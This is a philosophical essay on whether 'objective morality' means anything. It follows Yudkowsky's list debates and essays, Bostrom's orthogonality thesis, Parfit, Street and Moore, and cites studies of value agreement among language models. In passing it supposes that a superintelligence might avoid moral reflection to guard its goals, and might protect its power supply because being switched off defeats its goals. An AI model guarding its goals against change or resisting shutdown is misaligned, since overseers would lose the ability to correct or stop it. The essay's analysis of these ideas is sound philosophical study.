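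A defender might reply that people can build a useful instrument before they can define what it measures. The first makers of thermometers had no good theory of temperature, but they knew that boiling water is hotter than ice, and they could reject a thermometer that gave ice the higher reading. People could likewise test a superintelligence against clear moral cases, such as Bostrom's example of torturing innocent people for a little fun. Yudkowsky could not easily use this reply, because he distrusted evolved intuitions about goodness. If a superintelligence had recommended torture for fun, he would have had trouble telling whether it had made a moral discovery or was malfunctioning.

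Brown had a related worry, writing that he might be unable to tell a real proof of a morality from a flawed one. In reply, Yudkowsky summed up the objectivist's position as "I don't even understand the problem. Recurse on an IQ upgrade", meaning that one should become more intelligent and try again. That is sensible advice about a hard question, but it helps less with a question that may have no content. A more intelligent mind can find out what people meant by a phrase only if they meant something by it, though it might also find that they meant nothing.

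### The gods in Plato's *Euthyphro*

Plato described the same difficulty in the *Euthyphro*. Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that doing so is pious. When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro answers that it is what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods in the Greek stories quarrel, so one god may love an act that another hates, which would make it both pious and impious. They amend the definition so that an act is pious if all the gods love it, impious if they all hate it, and neither or both if they disagree.

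The amended definition has nearly the same structure as Yudkowsky's. Both give an answer where the gods or the superintelligences all agree, and may give none where they differ. Socrates then asks whether the gods love an act because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says that they love it because it is pious. Socrates replies that being loved by the gods is then only something that happens to pious acts, and that Euthyphro still hasn't said what piety is.

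If superintelligences choose acts because the acts are right, their choices are at best a way of recognising right acts. If acts are right because superintelligences choose them, their rightness can't have guided the choice, and superintelligences could have made torture right by choosing it. Yudkowsky's question for religious friends, whether God could make the Holocaust good by decree, applies to superintelligences too. Someone who answers that no choice of theirs could make it good is treating their choices as at most evidence of what is right.

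Believers can say that God is loving by nature and so would never command cruelty, which makes God's commands less arbitrary. Yudkowsky could not say the same of superintelligences, which are by definition only very capable. Someone could restrict the definition of morality to what benevolent superintelligences would choose, but would then have to explain why benevolence is the right quality to require, since malevolent superintelligences also make choices.

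### Whether ideal reasoners would agree

Either reading works best if superintelligences agree. The philosopher Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people, too, would have similar beliefs about what matters if everyone knew all the relevant facts that are not themselves about reasons or values, used the same normative concepts, thought carefully about the arguments, and was free of distorting influences. He thought that if people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, it would be hard to defend the view that they can recognise moral truths at all.

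Even if Parfit was right, the definition needs more than he claimed, because he was talking about beliefs and Yudkowsky was talking about choices. Parfit's conditions also include freedom from distortion, which is hard to check because someone who is sure of a moral truth will suspect that anyone who rejects it has a distorted view.

Sharon Street defended the opposite position in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She discusses, among other characters, an ideally coherent Caligula whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about the world, makes no mistakes in logic, and has no other values that conflict with his cruelty. Street holds that a person's reasons for acting depend on what follows from that person's own values. On her view, Caligula makes no mistake when he tortures people, though everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him.

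The title of Street's paper refers to an example of Parfit's. A man cares about pain in the normal way, except when he will feel it on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar, that the pain will hurt just as much, and that he will be the one to feel it. Parfit thought the man's preference plainly irrational. Street thinks that if the man is as coherent as the story says, he has no reason to care about pain on future Tuesdays, and that he seems irrational largely because nobody has ever met anyone like him.

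A realist can insist that Caligula has a reason to stop and is blind to it. Street's example doesn't refute that, but it shows that someone can be blind in this way without being bad at logic or ignorant of any other subject. Getting better at logic and learning more facts might therefore not remove the blindness, and a superintelligence could have it too.

### No universally compelling arguments

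By 2008 Yudkowsky had given up the hope that had made his definition attractive. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that for every argument, however convincing to people, some possible mind rejects it. He began by noting that even among minds that a programmer could specify in a trillion bits or less, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth chances to be false. This count alone doesn't prove much, since some claims about all minds are true, such as that they all obey the laws of physics.

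Yudkowsky's physical argument is stronger. It starts with a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a near copy with a trapdoor under the transistor. When the copy is about to accept the argument, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the copy rejects it. An argument that persuaded every possible mind would have to prevent this. Yudkowsky concluded that whether an argument compels belief depends on the mind that processes it.

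Yudkowsky's view in 2008 broke sharply with what he had told the Extropians. In the message with the definition, he had asked for "a chain of logic leading right back to a blank slate". He wrote that utilitarianism needs somebody to give the AI an unjustified goal labelled "happiness", whereas his own AI could start with all its goals at zero. In 2008 he thought that removing every assumption from a mind leaves you with a rock rather than a perfectly open-minded philosopher who is ready to hear the case for morality.

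The essay distinguishes two mistakes about AI and morality. Some people believe they know the one great moral principle and that any AI must come to accept it, and Yudkowsky named Geddes among them. Others admit they don't know what is right but hope that an AI free of human interference will find out. Yudkowsky called this hope less tainted and listed "Eliezer1996", his younger self, among those who held it. But he said it rests on a flawed understanding of freedom and won't work in real life.

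*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that the 2008 argument applies to every subject. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that lets you conclude B from "A" and "if A then B". Others expect the future to be unlike the past, and take the past failures of this policy as a sign that it is about to work. A mind that is certain each ball in an urn independently had a one-in-four chance of being red will still put the chance of the next ball being red at one in four after drawing three red balls in a row. Nobody infers from such minds that there is no truth about logic or urns, so minds that reject moral arguments don't show that there is no moral truth.

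A commenter on that post objected that people who ask for universally compelling arguments want ones that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, not a rock, and that physics seems to have such arguments. This narrower demand is the one that matters for Yudkowsky's definition, because a superintelligence with a grey man under its transistor, forcing it to reject an argument, may not be reasoning very well.

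The definition then depends heavily on what "sane" means. If a mind counts as sane only when it sees moral truths, sane superintelligences will agree about them, but only because the definition excludes the ones that don't. If sanity means skill in drawing true conclusions from many kinds of evidence, Street's Caligula is probably sane. One participant argued that a machine with wrong beliefs about morality fails by this standard too. Another replied that the machine might have no wrong beliefs, because it might know what is moral and not care.

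### Orthogonality

Bostrom (2012) generalized this possibility in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that, with few exceptions, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could want to cure every disease or to count grains of sand. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. One exception is a mind whose only goal is to be stupid, which would not stay superintelligent for long.

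The orthogonality thesis is compatible with objective morality, since a superintelligence could know every moral truth and keep making paperclips. But if the thesis is true, a superintelligence's choices are a poor definition of morality and an unreliable sign of it, because they depend on its goals.

In January 1999, Yudkowsky had accepted a test that supports the same conclusion. Elis had suggested taking a claim in favour of happiness and replacing "happiness" with "sadness", which he said sounds ridiculous but is no more arbitrary than the original. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that true statements are hard to change in this way. If the Sun went round the Earth, you would also have to give up general relativity, whereas you can swap two gods in a creation myth without changing anything else. Yudkowsky was attacking hedonism, but the test also applies to superintelligences. If Bostrom is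 right, a superintelligence's goal of curing diseases could be replaced with making paperclips without changing its understanding of physics or its planning. That makes the goal more like the choice of god in a myth than like a fact about the Sun.

The older view still has defenders, some of them on the Effective Altruism Forum. They reason that if some things really are worth pursuing, a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would notice this and, being rational, start to pursue them. Such a mind would need calculus and logic to take over the world, and they think it would be strange if it could discover those abstract truths but no moral ones. They also argue that because developers train AI systems rather than writing goals into them line by line, a system's goals might change as its understanding grows. On this view, a fully rational machine would give up the goal of making paperclips,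 just as a fully rational person would give up an indifference to what happens to them on future Tuesdays.

The Tuesday example is awkward for them because Parfit stipulated that the man has no false beliefs, which leaves nothing for greater intelligence to correct. People who call him irrational must mean that he fails to respond to a reason. They can't assume that intelligence includes responding to reasons of this kind, because the orthogonality thesis denies this. The comparison with calculus also has a weakness, since a machine can make paperclips perfectly well while being wrong about their value, whereas an engineer who gets calculus wrong will see her bridges fall down.

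A superintelligence might also protect its goals. If it wanted to make paperclips and suspected that thinking about morality would end that desire, it would have a reason not to think about morality, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Defenders of the older view can answer that it might happen to discover the moral truth before it was clever enough to see the danger. That would make moral convergence likely for some kinds of machine, but in 1999 Yudkowsky was hoping for something that held for all of them.

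*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason to reject orthogonality, at least for large language models. They learn by imitating human arguments, so they pick up human values along with human knowledge. This may well be true of language models, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible. It also explains how machines could agree about values without having discovered any moral truth.

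### What agreement or disagreement would show

If many superintelligences all made the same moral choices, then on the constitutive reading their agreement would settle what is objectively moral. On the evidential reading, somebody would still have to work out why they agree, and a moral truth that they have all found is only one possible reason.

Superintelligences might agree because they have a common origin, just as ten newspapers might agree because they printed the same agency report. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that there is a moral truth which superintelligences can find, and a 90 per cent chance that they would agree if there is one. If they all descend from one laboratory's software, they might have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing even without such a truth, so their agreement should raise your confidence only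 to about 53 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.85). If they came from civilisations that had never been in contact, the chance of agreement without a moral truth might be only 10 per cent, and their agreement should raise your confidence to 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that "there is a moral truth" has enough content to have a probability.

Today's language models are not superintelligences, but they show how much agreement a common origin can produce. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and worked out a scale of values for each model. More capable models had more similar scales, and the researchers suspected that overlapping training data was the reason. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit, with options that each served one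 of ten values. Profiles of how often each value won correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models. For pairs of people the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, though each person answered only about 110 questions, which makes the human profiles noisier. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the human average, as you would expect if they had learned it from people. Models agree less when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) put over 300,000 forced trade-offs to twelve models and found substantial divergence in more than 70,000. Models' choices also depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) placed the same choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, and the rates at which five models traded one outcome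 for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Models even agree where no answer is correct. When *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Models that learn from much the same web text can share a favourite value for the same reason that they share a favourite word, so their agreement is weak evidence that the value is correct.

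Even if superintelligences with separate origins agreed, something other than objective morality could explain it. *The Superintelligent Will* also defends the "instrumental convergence" thesis that minds with very different final goals will want many of the same means. A machine that cures diseases and a machine that counts sand both need energy, and both will fail if somebody switches them off. They would agree that one should protect one's power supply, but their agreement would show only that a power supply is useful. Yudkowsky's list of excluded choices would contain many entries of this sort. Perhaps no superintelligence would burn its last fuel for nothing, but only because that would be wasteful, which doesn't obviously make it morally wrong.

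Stronger evidence would come from choices that don't help the mind that makes them. An example would be superintelligences from unconnected civilisations all sparing a helpless species that was useless to them and lived on land they could have used. Even then, they might be doing so to show one another that they are safe to deal with, so an observer would want cases where nobody else was watching.

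Disagreement would be just as hard to interpret. There might be no moral truth to find, or it might be too hard for even superintelligences to find. Some might have found it and others not, or all might know it but only some care about it. A realist can choose any explanation except the first, so disagreement would not refute objective morality. But it would ruin the plan of learning about morality from a proxy, because people would have to decide which superintelligence to believe, and for that they would already need some idea of what is right.

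They would need one even if superintelligences agreed and every explanation from common origins or common needs had failed. Suppose superintelligences all agreed that everything should come in prime numbers, and rearranged forests and cities to make it so. Most people would conclude that superintelligences share a strange compulsion, and very few would conclude that prime numbers are good. If superintelligences all agreed instead that one should relieve suffering at some cost to oneself, many people would be willing to call that a moral discovery. Their agreement would be equally good evidence in both cases, but the second verdict fits better with what people already mean by "right", and a definition that mentions only superintelligences leaves that meaning out.

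## Finding the meaning in human moral reasoning

In a message of 4 December 1998, a month before Yudkowsky proposed defining morality by what superintelligences would choose, Bostrom considered the complaint that human morality is an arbitrary product of evolution. He couldn't see why that mattered, since the laws of physics may be arbitrary too and are no less real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it would be no surprise if their meaning had something to do with human concepts and concerns.

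Yudkowsky replied about three hours later that he feared human morality was wrong, not just arbitrary. He rewrote Bostrom's paragraph as a defence of the flat Earth, set 500 years earlier. In the parody, belief in a flat Earth may be an arbitrary effect of evolution, but human sacrifice is also arbitrary and no less good for that, and "real" and "true" are only words in a human language.

The parody shows that people can't make the Earth flat by agreeing that it is, even though "flat" is a human word. But Bostrom was talking about meaning, and the parody doesn't refute his point. Human speakers determined which shape "flat" refers to. Human concerns could similarly determine what people are asking when they ask what is good, without determining the answer. For example, "edible" refers to what humans can safely eat, but a death cap isn't edible even if everyone thinks it is.

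Yudkowsky was so doubtful at that time that he would say only that torturing innocent people for a little fun, Bostrom's example, was at least 90 per cent likely not to be right. He thought it possible that the ultimate good was intensity of experience, or that the torturer's joy counted and pain did not. He said he would still "cheerfully shoot" the torturer. Four years later he was looking for the meaning of "wrong" in how people reason when they use the word.

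### Cauliflower and murder

Yudkowsky's new attempt came out of his argument with Corbin. He had asked why "morally wrong" and "disapproved of by me and most people" would seem different even if they always applied to the same things. Corbin replied on 22 November 2002 that they couldn't always apply to the same things, because someone who calls taxation morally wrong can't point to a society or a majority that agrees. This is a good observation, but it undermines Corbin's own translation of "morally wrong", under which this speaker would be saying something obviously false about public opinion. Corbin also said that the moral wording conveys a claim that the act has "a universal failing" which anyone ought to be able to see, and that claim goes well beyond disapproval.

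Yudkowsky then described how he reasons about imagined changes in himself. If he imagines coming to like cauliflower, he judges it desirable that he should eat cauliflower in that future. If he imagines being warped into liking murder, he expects the warped Eliezer to commit murder, but he still judges the murder wrong. He compared this with arithmetic. A hypnotist might make him believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but when he imagines this, he doesn't imagine the sum changing.

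When Corbin asked him to say all this without the word "wrong", Yudkowsky replied the same evening with a four-part account of what it means for him to call something, X, morally wrong:

1. He makes decisions that try to prevent or reduce X.
2. These decisions don't automatically give way if he expects to feel differently about X later. With things he merely disapproves of, they do.
3. The difference comes from how he works out that X is undesirable. For cauliflower, the calculation includes his future dislike of the taste. For murder, it uses facts about the murder and needn't include his future opinion of it.
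4. If he reasons from premises that other people share, they may reach the same conclusion. He chooses the words "morally wrong" partly because he expects this.

He called the account far from complete, but its first three parts can be stated without moral words, because he defined "desirability" as the quantity a mind computes to choose between alternatives.

Corbin immediately accepted those three, and said that an objective analysis of the solar system would confirm the first. He objected to the fourth because perhaps only a minority of all humans who had lived since 200,000 BC would have held that murder is wrong, and even today, he said, "certain bad guys" don't share the premises. He added that even if God and all the philosophers announced that torturing kittens is fine, it would not be fine with him, though he couldn't imagine how either side would prove its case.

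Corbin could accept the first three parts so easily because they are facts about Yudkowsky. They explain when he uses the word "wrong" but not what he means by it. Similarly, someone who calls a bridge safe will usually be willing to walk across it, but the claim is about the bridge, not the speaker's willingness. Only the fourth part suggests what "murder is wrong" might mean, roughly that people's shared premises rule out murder, and Corbin rejected it.

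Yudkowsky admitted that he had not dealt with whether "right" and "wrong" refer to anything, and Ames brought this remark to SL4 the next day. Yudkowsky hoped the words would turn out to be like "true". Truth isn't a physical property of a belief, but people can explain it as the belief's correspondence with reality. He also argued that morality may not need a physical substance. Suppose murder did contain a substance of undesirability. People would still conclude that the events leading up to a murder, such as buying the poison, are undesirable, although these events contain none of the substance. Some undesirability would therefore come from reasoning alone, and perhaps all of it does.

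### Whether the judgment depends on the judge

A judgment can depend on the person who makes it without referring to that person. A small child in London who learns that the Earth is round may worry that people in Australia will fall off. She thinks of "down" as one direction in space, the same for everybody, so she imagines that in Sydney she would drop into the sky. Her idea of "down" doesn't refer to where she lives, but the direction she picks depends on it, because a child in Sydney would pick nearly the opposite direction and be just as sure.

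Yudkowsky had partly foreseen this problem. He noted that his model, in which murder is wrong whatever he thinks of it, exists in his head, but that this is different from a model in which the wrongness depends on his head. The distinction helps with a question that Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked him two days later: how could murder "seem" wrong to him in a sense distinct from how he thought about it? One can reply that the thought that the kettle is boiling is about the kettle, not the thinker. But the child's thoughts about "down" aren't about herself either, and she is still mistaken, because she supposes that "down" is a single direction.

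Atkins also objected that murder might sometimes be the least of several evils. Its wrongness would then depend on the circumstances, which an objective morality can allow. "Down" poses a different problem because its direction depends on who is judging.

The warped Eliezer would also pass Yudkowsky's test. Suppose the warping has made him think murder is right, and not merely enjoy it. When he imagines a future in which he condemns murder again, murder in that future still seems right to him. Both Eliezers find that their verdict doesn't depend on their opinion, but if there is a single fact about whether murder is right, at least one of them is mistaken. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a verdict is true. The hypnotised Eliezer would be equally confident that 2 + 2 = 5, but he could check by putting two pebbles next to two others and counting them. Yudkowsky offered no comparable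 check for murder.

The test shows that when people call an act wrong, they aren't just reporting a taste, because they don't expect the verdict to change when their tastes do. But people can also disapprove of an act even in a future where they would no longer mind it, so the test can't distinguish a firm attitude from a belief in a moral fact.

### Explaining and explaining away

On 3 December Corbin admitted "with great embarrassment" that he agreed with the logical positivists, and asked whether he was a moral relativist if "morally wrong" means only "I and most people disapprove". Yudkowsky thought this depended on what Corbin was denying with the word "only". He argued that someone who says "untrue" means only "I and most people disbelieve it" is a relativist about truth, but someone who merely notices that untruth and disbelief are connected has learned something about truth. He pointed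 out that people sometimes stop believing things, and asked what makes Corbin stop approving of something.

For Corbin, morality was like fitting a curve to data. He was sure that he disapproved of people starving, kittens being tortured and stupid actions being rewarded more than intelligent ones. He judged new cases by their similarity to fixed points like these, and changed his mind when a case came to resemble different ones. He applied this method to the case of a couple alone on an island who can either have no children or have a child and painlessly kill him at twelve. He came to see the first option as similar to never having a chance at life, and the second as similar to a good life that fell short of immortality. The comparison favours having the child, although Corbin wrote, apparently by mistake, that he approved of the first option. Most people would distrust the method because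 of this case, but Corbin could answer that their horror is another data point to fit.

Crocker had offered a different account of moral argument, in which "X is wrong" can mean that X leads to an outcome the speaker disapproves of, whatever the speaker feels about X itself. He disapproved of people going into business as astrologers, for example, but thought outlawing the practice would have worse results. On this account, people can settle many disputes by finding out what an act will do. The account doesn't explain disagreement about the outcomes themselves, though Crocker hoped nearly everyone could agree that the destruction of all life would be bad.

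Yudkowsky replied to Corbin with a list of five things that an account of morality would have to deal with:

- people see some moralities as better than others;
- at least sometimes, they widely agree about which are better;
- a person can consider an argument for a better morality than his own and be convinced by it;
- people can communicate such arguments to one another;
- they use the language of objective fact when they argue about morality.

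An account can explain these things by finding something real behind them, even if it consists of people's approvals and disapprovals, or explain them away by showing that they are illusions and why people have them. Adults explain "down" as the direction towards the centre of the Earth, but they explain away the enormous Moon on the horizon, which is no bigger than the Moon overhead. Yudkowsky classed his own work as explaining morality and thought that relativists generally explain it away, though he allowed that they might be correct.

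Corbin's curve-fitting account explains much of this list. Arguments change people's minds by showing them similarities they had missed, and people can pass these arguments on if they start from similar data points. Corbin partly conceded the last item. He now said that his translation was what people should mean by "morally wrong", but that in careful discussion they mean much more, such as that God is on their side, that they have deduced morality like a theorem, or that they can see what is right as he sees geographic facts in an atlas. Two weeks earlier he had written that the phrase could not possibly mean anything more than disapproval. But a claim to have God's support does mean something more, and it is false if there is no God. Corbin had moved from denying that the words have any further meaning towards denying that the further claims are true.

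Corbin did accept one objective standard, that a more consistent morality is a better one. His example was a notorious murderer who, as Corbin described him, enjoyed torturing women to death. The murderer presumably disapproved strongly of his own pain, yet he and his victims all had human nervous systems, and physically his suffering differed little from theirs. Corbin therefore accused the murderer of inconsistency, and admitted that this sounded "wimpish" next to what the absolutists say.

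The accusation of inconsistency fails if the murderer objects only to his own pain, just as Yudkowsky objects only to eating cauliflower himself. The murderer would then be as consistent as Street's Caligula. Anyone who calls him inconsistent must assume that it doesn't matter whose pain it is, and consistency alone doesn't require that assumption. Corbin himself had conceded that he held two value systems, one for what is good for the universe and one for what is good for him, and that he could not make them completely consistent.

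### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a plan that relied on human reasoning without trusting its present conclusions. A superintelligence should first work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". It should then act on these wishes where they agree, and leave people's options open where they don't.

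Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred has chosen A, but in a sense he wants B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he became that person, he would be horrified at his earlier decision, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

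The example extends the 2002 account. Fred's judgment that he should kill Steve depends on his hatred, though it doesn't mention it. Yudkowsky's procedure is to find such hidden dependence and correct for it where Fred would want it corrected. It can't correct for everything about Fred, because some of his wishes must remain to guide the correction.

Yudkowsky offered the procedure as a starting point for an AI, not as a definition of "right", but he came close to a definition when he explained why anyone should care about the result. He wrote that the best he could do was to take the reply he would give under these improved conditions "and call it the right answer". As in 1999, an idealised mind makes the choice, but that mind is now an improved version of the people concerned. It therefore starts with what they care about, and a superintelligence with unrelated goals, such as wanting everything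 to come in prime numbers, has no say.

This doesn't fully settle which ranking of actions to use. Yudkowsky joked that somebody could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, read messages in its waving leaves, and call the result Fred's extrapolated wish. Fred would object to that, but even sensible procedures may differ over how much to teach him, in what order, or which of his hopes for himself should count most. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating people as they would wish to be extrapolated, but finding out what they would wish already requires some method of extrapolation. He admitted that different satisfactory starting definitions might each converge on a different result. Finney's question about what singles out one ranking therefore remains open, though there are far fewer candidates.

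### "Right" as the name of a calculation

In his 2008 posts on the subject, Yudkowsky goes further and says what "right" refers to. The wiki page *Metaethics Sequence* dates most of them between 20 June and 22 August, and the central one is *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008). According to that essay, "right" names a particular calculation that human brains carry out. The calculation checks whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether there has been justice, and so on. Nobody can write all of it down, and it includes the arguments that would change the speaker's mind if he heard them.

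The calculation needs only a situation as its input, whereas whether peanuts are safe to eat also depends on the person. If a pill made Yudkowsky want to kill, a calculation based on his current wishes would then return "kill". The calculation he means by "right" doesn't use his current wishes, so it would still return "don't". In 2002 he had said that his reasoning about murder leaves out his future opinions. Six years later he made this part of the meaning of "right", and concluded that he had explained the apparent objectivity of morality without explaining it away.

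He also answered the question about reference that he had left open. If you divide 17 objects into groups of five, two are left over. A man who could not count, but whose brain showed him this remainder directly, as it shows him colours, might think that a pile carries its remainder like an electric charge. He would still be right that the pile has the same remainder as a pile of two, despite his mistake about what a remainder is. Rightness can likewise be a true description of an act without being an extra physical ingredient of it.

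Yudkowsky used the same idea against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who had argued that whatever natural property one identifies with goodness, it remains an open question whether things with that property are good. Yudkowsky replied that the question feels open because nobody can write out either "right" or the calculation in full. If people could, he argued, they would see that the two are identical. Moore could also ask why the standard that human brains happen to use should be the one that matters.

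In the essay, Yudkowsky also withdraws the fears of 1998. He wished he could ask his younger self how someone who knew nothing about morality could know that it did not consist of obeying Emperor Ming, the villain of *Flash Gordon*. To reject that rule, his younger self must already have known something about morality. Even if a great light in the sky told people that pain is better than happiness and that they should kill babies, they would still have to decide whether to obey it. This is close to Bostrom's position, since people can't begin to ask what is good without some grasp of what the word means.

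In an objective morality of this kind, whether an act is right does not depend on anyone's opinion or on who is asking. But by then Yudkowsky no longer hoped that every capable reasoner would come to follow it.

### The charge of relativism

Many readers thought this was relativism under another name. A LessWrong member writing as Roko argued in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* (2010) that it makes no practical difference whether one calls the view realist. He defined strong moral realism as the claim that all or nearly all beings, given enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world, would agree on what state the universe ought to be in. Yudkowsky's view doesn't predict this agreement, because aliens would have no reason to arrive at the human list of good things and wouldn't replace their own list with it even if they learned how humans came by it. Roko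 thought that calling such a list "true goodness" only pins a "Grand Badge Of Authority" on it.

In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky agreed that a theory which refers to particular agents is relativist, but denied that his does. His example was the Babyeaters, an imaginary alien species that eats its babies. He said that eating babies would be wrong even if humans wanted to do it, whereas a relativist would say that it would then be right for them. In his view, saving babies is right because children should live and be happy, a reason that doesn't refer to humans. He appeals to human brains to explain why he uses the word "right" for this calculation, but not to justify saving anyone.

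A comparison with the metre shows what is right about Yudkowsky's reply. From 1889 to 1960, the distance between two marks on a metal bar near Paris defined the metre. If the makers had put the marks further apart, "metre" would have meant a greater length, but Mont Blanc would have been no higher. In Yudkowsky's account, human brains fix the meaning of "right" as the bar fixed the meaning of "metre", so he can consistently deny that what is right would change if human brains were different.

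But on this account the Babyeaters aren't making a mistake, any more than someone who measures Mont Blanc in feet is. Yudkowsky accepted this. He thought that once people and Babyeaters could translate each other's words, they would agree about what is moral and what is "babyeating", but would care about different things. One critic in the discussion understood that "right" would keep its reference even if humans changed, but still wanted to know what was special about this calculation, when Yudkowsky could have called countless others "right". Yudkowsky can say that it is the one that protects children, but he would then be judging the calculation by its own standard. He thought some circularity of this kind was unavoidable, because a mind without any standards has nothing to judge with.

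A more damaging objection in the same discussion concerned moral disagreement. One commenter imagined someone saying that morality is about protecting freedoms, and that when Spaniards seem to disagree, translators have wrongly used "morality" for something else, to do with family, duty and honour. An opponent of the abolitionists could say the same about them, even though both sides speak the same language. The commenter thought it absurd to treat these moral disagreements as misunderstandings about words. Philosophers discuss the same problem using an imaginary planet called Moral Twin Earth.

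Yudkowsky's defence relies on human psychology. *The Meaning of Right* argued that the calculation includes the arguments that would move a person, so two people who disagree today might agree if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. On this view a slave owner could be mistaken by his own standard as well as by an abolitionist's. But Yudkowsky granted that two people might still disagree after all that thought. He imagined three people who find a pie, one of them a psychopath who insists on having all of it. Fairness, he said, means that each gets a third, whether or not everyone thinks so. If the psychopath's calculation really is different, however, the psychopath doesn't disagree with the others about what is fair, but merely doesn't care. This is Corbin's point about "bad guys" again. A few of them aren't a problem, but the account can't establish in advance how many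 people share the calculation that gives "right" its meaning.

Yudkowsky felt that his critics had missed something. He told Roko that Roko had understood perhaps 75 per cent of the points and had completely missed one. According to the Alignment Forum's page on metaethics, Yudkowsky worried that his posts had failed to convey the central point. At least one critic replied that he understood it and still thought the view relativist. Both sides agreed that pills can't make killing right and that no argument will persuade every possible mind, so much of the remaining dispute was over the word "relativist".

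### Several meanings at once

In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser doubted that moral words have a single meaning. He proposed treating "good" and "ought" like "sound" in the question of whether a tree makes a sound if it falls where nobody can hear it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience, and once people have said which they mean, they have nothing left to argue about. If the writer Sam Harris uses "better" to mean whatever increases the wellbeing of conscious creatures, one can look for evidence about whether welfare states are better than religious dictatorships. If the theologian William Lane Craig uses "ought" to mean what a just and loving God approves of, Muehlhauser's answer is that no such God exists.

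He similarly distinguished three senses of "objective": independent of minds altogether, independent of the opinions of any sentient being, and independent of human opinions. Harris's morality isn't objective in the first sense, because wellbeing is a state of minds, but it is in the other two. Craig's is objective only in the third sense, since it depends on God's opinion. A morality consisting of the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee, would also be objective only in the third sense, which suggests that this sense is a weak one.

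This method gives Finney a definite answer for every clearly stated definition, but it makes disagreement disappear too easily. Harris and Craig think they are discussing the same subject, and if each states a definition, they will go on to argue about which one captures what people ought to do. The method also doesn't help someone who wants to do what is right but doesn't know what she means by "right", and Finney and Corbin were in much the same position. Muehlhauser acknowledged this. He thought a more "empathic" inquiry would have to work out which mental processes lead her to ask the question, and he promised to take this up in later posts. He never wrote them, but he eventually published a summary of his first thoughts on the subject as a conclusion to the series, *No-Nonsense Metaethics*.

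Even a complete description of those processes might not settle whether objective morality exists. Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that the things we could call "value" may fit the name only imperfectly, and that what to make of this is mainly a matter of temperament. Lewis preferred to say calmly that value, like simultaneity, is not quite what some people took it to be. Yudkowsky's calculation is a similarly imperfect fit for the name "objective morality". Someone who requires only that opinions can't change an objective morality may accept the calculation, but someone who also requires that the Babyeaters be persuaded by it will not.

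## How philosophical realists and error theorists give the phrase content

Finney and Corbin never got an explanation of objective morality that satisfied them. Long before the lists existed, academic philosophers had been trying to give such an explanation or to show that nobody needs one. Some hold that the central moral concept is clear even though nobody can define it. Others hold that moral words name natural properties, as "water" names H₂O, so people can use the words without knowing which properties they name. Ronald Dworkin and Simon Blackburn, who disagreed about much else, both treated "cruelty is objectively wrong" as a moral judgment like any other. Error theorists think people understand claims about objective morality well enough to see that the claims are false.

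### Moore's indefinable "good"

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought goodness was simple in the way that yellow is. You can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but yellow has no parts to list. People also knew what yellow was long before physicists could say which wavelengths of light look yellow.

Moore's argument starts with any definition of "good", such as "'good' means 'pleasant'". If that were correct, asking whether pleasant things are good would be the same as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, which nobody needs to ask. But someone can seriously wonder whether the pleasure a bully takes in his victim's tears is good. She understands the question even if she answers yes, so "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". Moore thought every other definition would leave a similar question open.

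Moore saw that if "good" had no definition and did not stand for something simple either, it would mean nothing, and there would be no such subject as ethics. He rejected this possibility by asking readers to attend to their own thoughts. When you wonder whether pleasure is good, you can tell that you aren't wondering whether pleasure is pleasant, so you must have something else in mind. Finney's suspicion 95 years later was close to the possibility Moore rejected. If Moore was right, Finney's circle is to be expected, because any attempt to define a simple concept will end up circular.

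Moore's argument is weaker against definitions than he believed, since a question can feel open merely because the definition is unfamiliar. A carpenter who recognises circles at a glance may still wonder whether a circle is the set of points the same distance from a centre, even though that definition is correct. But this objection doesn't apply to Moore's appeal to what people find in their own minds, and later philosophers who think that moral concepts are primitive rely on a similar appeal.

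### Parfit and Williams on reasons

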